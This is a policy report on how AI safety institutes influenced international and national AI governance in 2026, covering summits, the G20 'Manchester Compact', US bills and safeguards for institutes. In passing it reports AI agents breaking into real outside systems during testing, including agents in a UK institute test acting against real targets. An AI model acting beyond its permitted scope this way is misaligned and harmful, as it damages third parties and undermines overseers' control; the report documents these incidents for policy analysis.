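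Developers would find it harder to replace the institutes in two other kinds of work: tests that draw on classified knowledge about weapons, and comparisons between companies' models. Governments are unlikely to share such knowledge widely with private evaluators. Comparing companies requires an evaluator that can run the same test on rival models, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and a developer may not want its embedded evaluator to carry results to and from a competitor. A company that wanted to do without the institutes could still point to its evaluators and say that outsiders had already examined the model. As long as access is voluntary, an institute could not formally require the company to let it test the model too.

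## Did safety return to international agendas in 2026, and what brought it back?

Safety returned to international agendas in 2026, but mainly in speeches, scientific reports and plans for 2027. By early December none of the main forums had agreed binding rules for frontier models. Leaders started talking about safety again largely because AI agents broke into outside systems during testing that summer. The institutes mattered most in Britain, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted the UK institute's warning to Parliament and gave the institute the job of proposing international standards.

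### The G7 at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had signed his order on models that can hack, and governments had known about Anthropic's Mythos since April. Yet the leaders' main safety commitments were about children. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing and discussion summary (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), lists commitments to chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and to joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The leaders also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

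The G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process, the group's own tool for frontier safety, in their texts. Officials had updated the framework through which developers report on the Hiroshima code of conduct in May, around the time of a meeting of the G7's digital ministers.

Companies had a larger role at Évian than the institutes did. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. They mention no role for an institute. Even at the 2025 Kananaskis summit, which issued a statement on prosperity, Britain and Canada separately reached an agreement that included a partnership between their institutes, according to *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025).

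### The United Nations

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Governments had committed to the dialogue in 2024, so Mythos and the summer's incidents don't explain why it was held.

"Safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's four themes. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use or shape AI. The American speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, emphasised adoption and economic growth. Some of the experts who discussed the meeting with Tanner and colleagues later that month saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to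 influence global AI governance. Others found it abstract, and none of them described an agreement on frontier models.

The dialogue also received the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all the UN's regions and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling agents lagged behind. It also described a dilemma familiar to the institutes: governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

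The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's work. That protects the panel from the line-by-line bargaining that weakens IPCC summaries, but it also lets a government welcome the report without committing to act on it. The panel's remit lasts three years, while the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology used the UN's meetings in Geneva to promote its own approach to testing. At the AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency held that same week, the academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools and benchmarks. China is not in the institutes' Network, so a country that wants help with testing may soon have two groups to choose from.

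### September and October

AI safety reached a more powerful forum in September. The Associated Press reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the institutes test, briefed the UN Security Council. The briefing put the risks of AI before the body responsible for international peace, but it does not oblige governments to act.

After a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. In July, participants in the Brookings discussion had doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents with freely downloadable models. The new channel is close to what they had in mind. It could prevent one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for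 a deliberate attack by the other, but it does not limit what developers in either country may build. To use it well, each side would need technical staff to work out what an agent did and why. The US centre has such staff, although the administration has mostly given the lead on AI security to other agencies.

By mid-October, 20 countries and the EU had called for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the joint statement, according to *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House. Signatories include Australia, Canada and Singapore, so with the EU at least four of the Network's ten members supported it. Britain did not sign, despite having the best-funded institute. The statement is only a call to action, but it addresses the risk that the New Delhi declaration left out eight months earlier.

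### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI "at the heart" of the presidency. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for transparency, access and safe development, as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

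He gave more detail to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, on 30 November. He wants the G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would have four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
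- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, including science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The third guardrail describes the institutes' own work. Burnham also offered the UK institute's expertise to other countries and to developers who want an independent evaluation. He said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. This is a larger role than any of the last three AI summits gave an institute. Unlike the thresholds promised at Seoul, the standards are the job of a named body with a deadline.

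Burnham's proposal leaves open who the "independent experts" would be. They could work for a government institute, a private auditor paid by the developer, or the developer itself. He also did not say whether they would see a model before release, or what would happen if they found that a developer was managing its risks badly. A G20 text could endorse independent checks without changing the existing voluntary arrangements.

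Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, but adds that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. According to the UN panel, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so an agreement without them would leave out about nine-tenths of it.

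American participation is far from certain. The United States boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, where the other leaders adopted a declaration that covered responsible AI governance, according to *The UK Should Be the G20’s Bridge Builder*, from the South African research institute SAIIA. The G20 can therefore adopt a text on AI without the United States.

British officials seem to know this. One senior figure told Politico that Britain needed something like a "coalition of the willing", according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Politico expected Burnham to start private talks rather than make any substantive move in Miami, where he would take over the presidency from Trump. Few people knew what form the compact would take.

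### The International AI Safety Report

The institutes' most lasting contribution to international discussion may be to the International AI Safety Report, which doesn't require access to unreleased models. The report began when governments at Bletchley Park backed a shared scientific account of AI's risks, and Bengio has chaired it since then. It is separate from the report of the UN panel that he co-chairs.

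More than 100 experts write the report, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. The UK institute has brought the experts together and provided the secretariat, and the British government owns the copyright but lets anyone reuse the text. The report's authority therefore comes largely from people outside the institute. This may make foreign governments more willing to accept the findings, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the report's influence is due to the institute.

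The clearest official use of the international report is in California, where a state law, SB 53, requires public reporting on four categories of risk. The law draws on both the international report and California's own study of frontier AI. Legislators could have written it without the international report, but the report's categories can help determine what a developer must disclose, which no summit declaration has done.

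Experts at the Brookings discussion also said that the report's three main categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and affect how Chinese officials track problems. Tanner and colleagues did not name the speakers, so their remarks are weaker evidence than the text of a statute. If the speakers are right, the report has reached a government outside the Network.

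The same experts noticed different forums beginning to describe AI's risks in similar terms, and partly credited the international report and the UN panel's report. Both reports raise concerns about biosecurity, jobs and individual autonomy, and identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Still, governments that use the same categories can at least compare incidents, and New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident for this purpose.

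### What brought safety back?

There are three main explanations for the renewed attention to safety: the new models' cyber capabilities, the summer's incidents, and the evidence that institutes published. The order of events helps tell them apart.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview | New capability |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on models that can hack | Government response |
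| 15–17 June | G7 leaders meet at Évian | Forum |
| 6–7 July | UN Global Dialogue in Geneva | Forum |
| Mid-July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Incident |
| 4 August | The UK institute discloses that agents in its own test acted against real targets | Incident and institute evidence |
| September | Security Council briefing; US-China dialogue; White House accord; Burnham's G20 promise | Government response |
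| By mid-October | 20 countries and the EU call for control of frontier models | Government response |
| 28 November | Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) discloses a cyberattack | Incident |
| 29 November | The UK institute's directors write to Burnham | Institute evidence |
| 30 November | Burnham cites the attack and the letter, and proposes the compact | Government response |

The jump in cyber capability best explains what the American government did in June, since Trump signed his order before any of the summer's break-ins. But it had little visible effect on the G7. The leaders met two months after Mythos appeared, and their safety commitments were about children. The jump convinced security agencies that they had a problem, but it did not lead heads of government to negotiate about it.

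The incidents fit the diplomatic calendar better, since the Security Council briefing, the US-China announcement, Burnham's promise and the joint statement all came after mid-July. A break-in is also easier for a politician to use than a test score, because it has a victim and needs no technical explanation. Dramatic events like this start Downs's cycle of attention, and Haas thought such shocks would send officials to experts.

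Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had made a similar prediction in March, arguing that a crisis could bring about lasting international change if decision-makers had prepared for it. It recommended having treaty texts and "red lines" ready so that governments could adopt them quickly when a crisis came. The events of 2026 support the first half of this theory more than the second. Attention came within weeks, but governments had no agreed text to adopt, and Britain was still preparing its proposed standards more than four months after the Hugging Face attack.

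Timing alone cannot prove that the incidents caused the change. The UN dialogue was already scheduled, and Britain would have held the G20 presidency anyway. Burnham took office only in July, so he had no record on AI as prime minister before the incidents. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying the issue seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he arrived. He made his G20 promise about two months later.

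### What the UK institute's letter changed

The best evidence for the institutes' own influence comes from the last days of November. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham that developers were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They thought "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. They also warned of a lack of reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

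The next day Burnham read MPs the directors' main conclusion that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He included their statement that they remained highly uncertain. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* also connects his remarks with the institute's measurements. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to less than five months.

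The institute's influence is easiest to see in the subject Burnham chose. The attack on the DWP was a reason to worry about hackers who use AI, but it gave him no particular reason to talk about systems that improve themselves. Yet he made human control the central principle of the proposed compact, an idea that matches the letter much more closely than it matches the attack.

10 Downing Street attributed Burnham's view of self-improving AI to conversations with both the institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, a day before the date on the letter. Amodei had also published a second essay on pacing the frontier that month, which called for testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. If company heads and government testers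 gave the prime minister the same warning in the same week, outsiders cannot tell which of them persuaded him. The institute probably made the warning easier to repeat in public, since MPs might suspect a developer of exaggerating the power of its products.

The letter also came too late to explain why AI was on the G20 agenda, because Burnham had announced that in September. It probably did affect the content and urgency of his plan. He asked the institute to publish the letter on the afternoon he appeared before the committee, so he was using it to support a case he had already decided to make. But he also gave the institute new work at the same time and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, so the advice did more than support his case.

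The DWP attack is weaker evidence about AI than the headlines suggest. Burnham inferred from its speed and nature that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that increase could be because victims had begun looking for signs of AI after months of news about it.

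Alarm had spread beyond the technology ministries by then. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for more international cooperation to test new models after the bank warned of risks from frontier AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Central banks have their own reasons to want models tested for the ability to break into payment systems, and those reasons will remain when ministers turn to other issues.

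The three explanations overlap. More capable models made the summer's incidents possible. The UK institute measured those capabilities and, in its own testing, caused one of the incidents, so its August report was both institute evidence and a frightening event. The incidents seem to have brought leaders' attention back to safety, while the institute helped one leader decide what to say about the danger.

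### The case against a real return

The US government, the most powerful one involved, has not accepted that AI development should slow down. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI. His government also resists international regulation, and Politico identified this resistance as the main obstacle to the Manchester Compact.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies on 29 September. This was a change of tone from Vance's speech in Paris. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that neglected its internal controls or outside audit would face no legal penalty under it. It also contains nothing like the companies' promise at Seoul to hold back a model that crosses a threshold.

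Prosperity also remained the main subject of several forums. In late June the State Department held a summit on Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. The United States and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth statement there on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". Fewer countries later signed the Norwegian and Finnish statement on controlling frontier models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the June signatories signed before the summer's incidents, but nothing suggests that they have since withdrawn their support.

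In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a way to help countries build their own AI capabilities. No Western country joined, and participants in the Brookings discussion thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. A new UN-backed commission of heads of state and technology executives, which first met that month, prioritized the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. For many governments, access to AI is still more pressing than controlling it. Washington's restrictions on Fable 5 reinforced this, and many Pax Silica members sought reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

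Some of the new statements on safety require so little that a developer can agree with them and still release its next model on schedule. On 4 December, King Charles hosted representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at Buckingham Palace, where the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for responsible AI. One is that humans must always be in control, because the "stakes are ultimate", according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

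Britain's own laws also lag behind its diplomacy. The government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), even though MPs and peers have pressed for stronger oversight at home. It is considering a legal duty to report serious AI incidents. The cyber security and resilience bill it has promised to pass toughens the rules for hospitals, energy companies, data centres and other possible targets, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would help Britain withstand an attack, but it would not give the UK institute any right to examine the AI model used in one.

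A reasonable argument for this order is that a British law going much further than other countries' laws could lead developers to release their models in Britain later, or not at all. A common standard would avoid that. But the G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until late November 2027, and Burnham himself told MPs that the world could not wait that long to act. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Ministers could do that without American or Chinese consent. British law does not currently require the independent checks that Burnham is asking other governments to endorse.

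## What would make an institute's influence last?

Six safeguards could help an institute keep its influence: a founding law, multi-year funding, a legal right to test models, a right to publish, a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, and a fixed role in government decisions. The UK institute has only the multi-year funding, and the US centre has none of the six. The American bill that has advanced furthest would give the centre a founding law and a bigger authorised budget, but developers could still refuse its tests and the commerce secretary could dismiss its director.

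### The bills in Congress

Most of the American proposals began as one draft. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page Great American AI Act. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), they split it into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The provision that drew the most opposition would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

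After the split, the centre had its own bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would establish it by law within NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its director could sign voluntary agreements with developers and run both classified and unclassified evaluations, but could not make or enforce rules.

The safety rules for developers went into the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell an under secretary about critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Private organisations licensed by the under secretary would also assess the largest developers on a continuing basis. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or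 internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The most demanding of these bills is the American AI Security Act, written by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine it and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The strongest right to test in any of these bills would therefore belong to the NSA, which had already taken a leading role in cyber testing in June.

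| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who examines models or developers | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split into 11 bills | The US centre and licensed private auditors | Not in the centre's tests; large developers must hire an auditor |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Approved by committee on 25 June; sponsor seeking a floor vote | The US centre | No |
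| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced on 23 July; Trahan is rewriting it | Licensed private auditors | Yes, if very large |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November; before two committees | NSA | Yes, for the models it covers |

### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million for the centre in each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that "insufficient" at the committee vote and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, a Russian newspaper report, instead gives $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. It uses the centre's name from the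 June draft, so it probably describes that draft rather than the bill the committee approved.

The centre cannot spend either sum unless Congress separately appropriates it, because an authorisation only sets out what Congress may provide. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, appropriators gave NIST's AI research "no less than" $55 million for fiscal 2026, including "up to" $10 million for the centre. This wording guarantees a minimum for NIST's AI research but not for the centre.

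The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports NIST's research on AI, quantum science and the climate as a way to "enhance American competitiveness". This passage, in the opening summary, offers the agency general support but makes no specific commitment to the centre. By mid-November, the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not said when it would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The government was running on temporary funding until 11 December.

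### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces of his package for a vote in December, and after the election he still wanted to pass it before the Democrats took over. The centre's supporters therefore have to choose between a weak law now and the chance of a stronger one later. The committee approved the centre's bill unanimously, but a combined package could revive the dispute over state laws.

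A stronger law is far from certain, since President Trump can veto it. Overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to do so. Trahan may go ahead with the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one and would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

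The new majority can do more through investigations, which don't need the president's signature. Its committee chairs will be able to subpoena the centre's unpublished assessments or the secret testing framework. Investigations could restore some of the centre's influence on the public debate even if no bill passes. But they could also make Republicans see the centre as a tool of the Democrats, and a similar suspicion helped to end the Office of Technology Assessment.

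Some Democrats want to start again with a new agency. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, proposes an independent AI safety agency. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate intelligence committee, would have NIST lead the testing instead. A new agency could take over the centre's staff and give them more power, but it could also leave the centre with little to do.

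### What Britain has promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which belongs to government but runs its own daily affairs. Two years later, the government has introduced no such bill.

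In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator would help the institute if it had to use the institute's evidence, but a regulator with its own testers would compete with the institute for staff. The government still wants an international agreement first, and if it waits for the Manchester summit, a British law is unlikely before 2028.

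Strict national rules could delay AI releases in Britain, which is a fair argument against compulsory testing but not against giving the institute a legal basis. A short act could set out its duties and protect its right to publish without requiring anything of developers.

### A founding law and a secure budget

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick changed the US centre's name and tasks by issuing a statement. If Congress had written the centre's duties into law, only another act of Congress could have removed them. But a founding law can't keep a body staffed. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its staff even though the law that created it remained in force.

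The main drawback of a law is that it locks in the priorities of the politicians who pass it. The AI Security and Innovation Act concentrates on security threats and on comparisons with "foreign adversaries". The centre's director could add other work that served these purposes, but giving equal weight to bias would probably require new legislation.

Congress can avoid some of this rigidity by leaving technical definitions to the centre. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers may soon get dangerous capabilities with less computing than that. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the centre would define which systems count and could update the definition.

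Multi-year funding would let an institute hire permanent staff, which the US centre cannot safely do with its temporary loan. This funding costs little relative to national spending, but it gives elected politicians less control over priorities and the institute less need to prove its worth each year. An annual public report on the institute's goals and results would partly address that concern. The AI Security and Innovation Act requires the commerce secretary to send one to Congress.

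The same bill authorises money for six years, but its provisions expire five years after enactment. If it passed in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis about three months into the last funded year. The bill also limits the centre to 15 specialists hired outside the normal federal rules on appointments and pay. Obernolte tried to remove this limit too, then withdrew the amendment. With a flat $20 million a year, the centre would also struggle to pay for longer tests of more capable agents, which need more computing power.

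### A protected director and a right to publish

Collin Burns lasted four days as director of the US centre, and Chris Fall lasted three months. A fixed term, with dismissal only for serious misconduct or incapacity, might have kept Burns in the post. The AI Security and Innovation Act sets no fixed term and doesn't limit the grounds for dismissal, so it would not have protected either man. It does require the commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, to appoint a qualified person within three months, which might have ended the long vacancy after Fall.

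Protecting a director from dismissal may leave a government stuck with someone who turns out to be bad at the job. It also doesn't guarantee influence, because a president who distrusts the director can stop inviting him to meetings. American courts have given presidents broad power over executive officials, so a strict protection might not survive a legal challenge. Requiring the secretary to explain a dismissal to Congress would be a weaker protection, but it would at least make a politically motivated dismissal more embarrassing.

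A director protected from dismissal would find it easier to publish unwelcome results. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the director "may" publish an evaluation when the director thinks it appropriate. That permission would probably not have prevented the halt in June 2026, since a director whom the secretary can dismiss has good reason to act on the secretary's hints.

The bill's confidentiality clause could create a further obstacle, because the centre could not make public any information a developer supplied without the developer's consent. If a company hands over an unreleased model and the centre discovers that it can design a weapon, the bill leaves unclear whether that discovery is the centre's own evaluation or the company's information. A company that wanted to suppress a damaging report could argue that it is the company's information.

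A duty to publish would be stronger than permission, but it could help attackers and discourage developers from sharing unfinished models. A better rule would require a summary within a fixed time after a model's release, with dangerous details removed. If the director wanted to withhold the whole report, a committee of legislators with security clearance could review the reasons. The institute would still lose some goodwill among developers. But if developers accept tests only if the results stay secret, the institute can do little more than advise them.

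### A right to test

Compulsory access would prevent a repeat of 2024, when some developers reportedly had not given the UK institute access to their models. It would also remove the pressure to concentrate on tests that developers like. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace government reviews because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

A British law might not have given the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but an American company under pressure from the White House could respond by delaying its British release. The country where the developer is based has much more leverage, so an American law would do more for early testing worldwide, provided the US government shared the results.

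Compulsory tests also need enough testers. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer can release a model if the government misses its testing deadline. The rule protects companies from endless delay, but a future administration that disliked the law could defeat it by hiring too few testers. Deadlines are already a problem for the UK institute, which could not finish testing GPT-6 Astra before its release.

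The most serious objection to legal powers is that developers would do only what the law requires. Testers often learn most from help that is hard to specify in law, such as an engineer's explanation of how a filter works or access to an early version with its safeguards removed. The EU AI Office's failure to get early access to Mythos suggests that legal powers don't guarantee this help, but one case isn't enough to show that they stop developers from cooperating.

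Developers probably have most reason to fear punishment, so a government could let one body examine models and another impose penalties. The National Transportation Safety Board already investigates on similar terms. House Republicans have proposed a comparable board in the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. However, it would investigate after the harm, whereas an institute has to examine a model beforehand.

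### A place in the decision

When officials restricted Mythos and Fable in June 2026, no law required anyone to consider the centre's evidence. The AI Security and Innovation Act would partly correct this. The president's staff would have to include the centre's director in any "interagency process" they convened on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The Act would have brought the centre into the first discussions about Mythos only if calls among a few senior officials count as such a process.

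The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give the centre's evidence a more definite use, because the commerce secretary would need grounds for finding an imminent catastrophic risk and the centre would be an obvious source. But Obernolte's two bills may conflict. The confidentiality clause in the centre's bill would bar any government from using information that a developer shared with the centre to regulate the developer's related activities. If the centre discovered an imminent danger in a model it was testing under a voluntary agreement, the developer could argue that the secretary was not allowed to act on the finding. Congress would need to make an exception for emergencies.

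Such an exception would make some developers more cautious about what they share. It is still worthwhile for the gravest dangers, because a government gains nothing from a test that reveals one if it isn't allowed to act on it. The confidentiality clause makes more sense for ordinary faults, since the developer can usually fix them and has no reason to want them exploited.

An institute can also get attention by being close to the head of government, as the UK institute has under Andy Burnham. This is faster than waiting for a law, and no law can make a prime minister take an adviser seriously. But the access depends on one person's interest, and it may tempt the institute's leaders to avoid findings that embarrass him. The next prime minister could move the institute again or ignore its advice.

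A law requiring ministers to answer the institute's most serious warnings in writing would be less valuable than Burnham's attention, but it would still apply under a successor with no interest in AI. The institute could then report to ministers often without depending on their goodwill for a reply. Ministers could still reject the advice. They need that right because an institute can judge how dangerous a model is but has no mandate to decide how much danger the public should accept.

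### Leave the institutes alone, or give the job to others?

The UK institute's success without a founding law is the best argument for keeping things as they are. It has more money than any similar body, its findings are influential, and it gets early access to many leading models. Because it isn't bound by formal procedure, it can create a new test within weeks, as it did after the July incident. Passing a bill would take much longer and would give opponents a chance to narrow the institute's work.

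This argument relies on a period of favourable politics. Three British prime ministers in a row chose to support the institute, so its informal arrangements have not yet faced a hostile one. The US centre had similar arrangements, and a hostile administration could change them within months. Flexibility is much more useful in deciding how to test a model than in deciding whether the tester may publish, and a law can protect publication without prescribing any method of testing.

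Others would give the main duty to licensed private auditors. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law and has auditors judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, adds that competing auditors would keep improving their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any that proved unreliable. Auditors could also follow a company all year, while the institutes can examine only some models, each for a few weeks.

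But under the June draft, a developer would choose and hire its own auditor. Auditors may compete for customers by being lenient, and the government may not discover this until a model causes harm. The draft's standard would leave plenty of room for leniency, because protection against catastrophic risk would be acceptable if it ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed that risk. A developer that predicted enormous economic gains could use them to justify a considerable chance of disaster, and its auditor would have to judge the prediction as well as the danger.

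An auditor also checks the developer's plan and whether the developer follows it. The institutes could instead test what a model can do and use the results to check the auditor's work. If an auditor approved a company's protections against misuse in biology and government testers then got past them in an afternoon, the licensing authority would have a reason to examine that auditor's other work. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the June draft would have had the US centre certify the auditors and receive their reports. In the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary does the licensing. This keeps the centre's testers out of disputes over licences, but their results would affect an auditor's licence only if the under secretary chose to use them.
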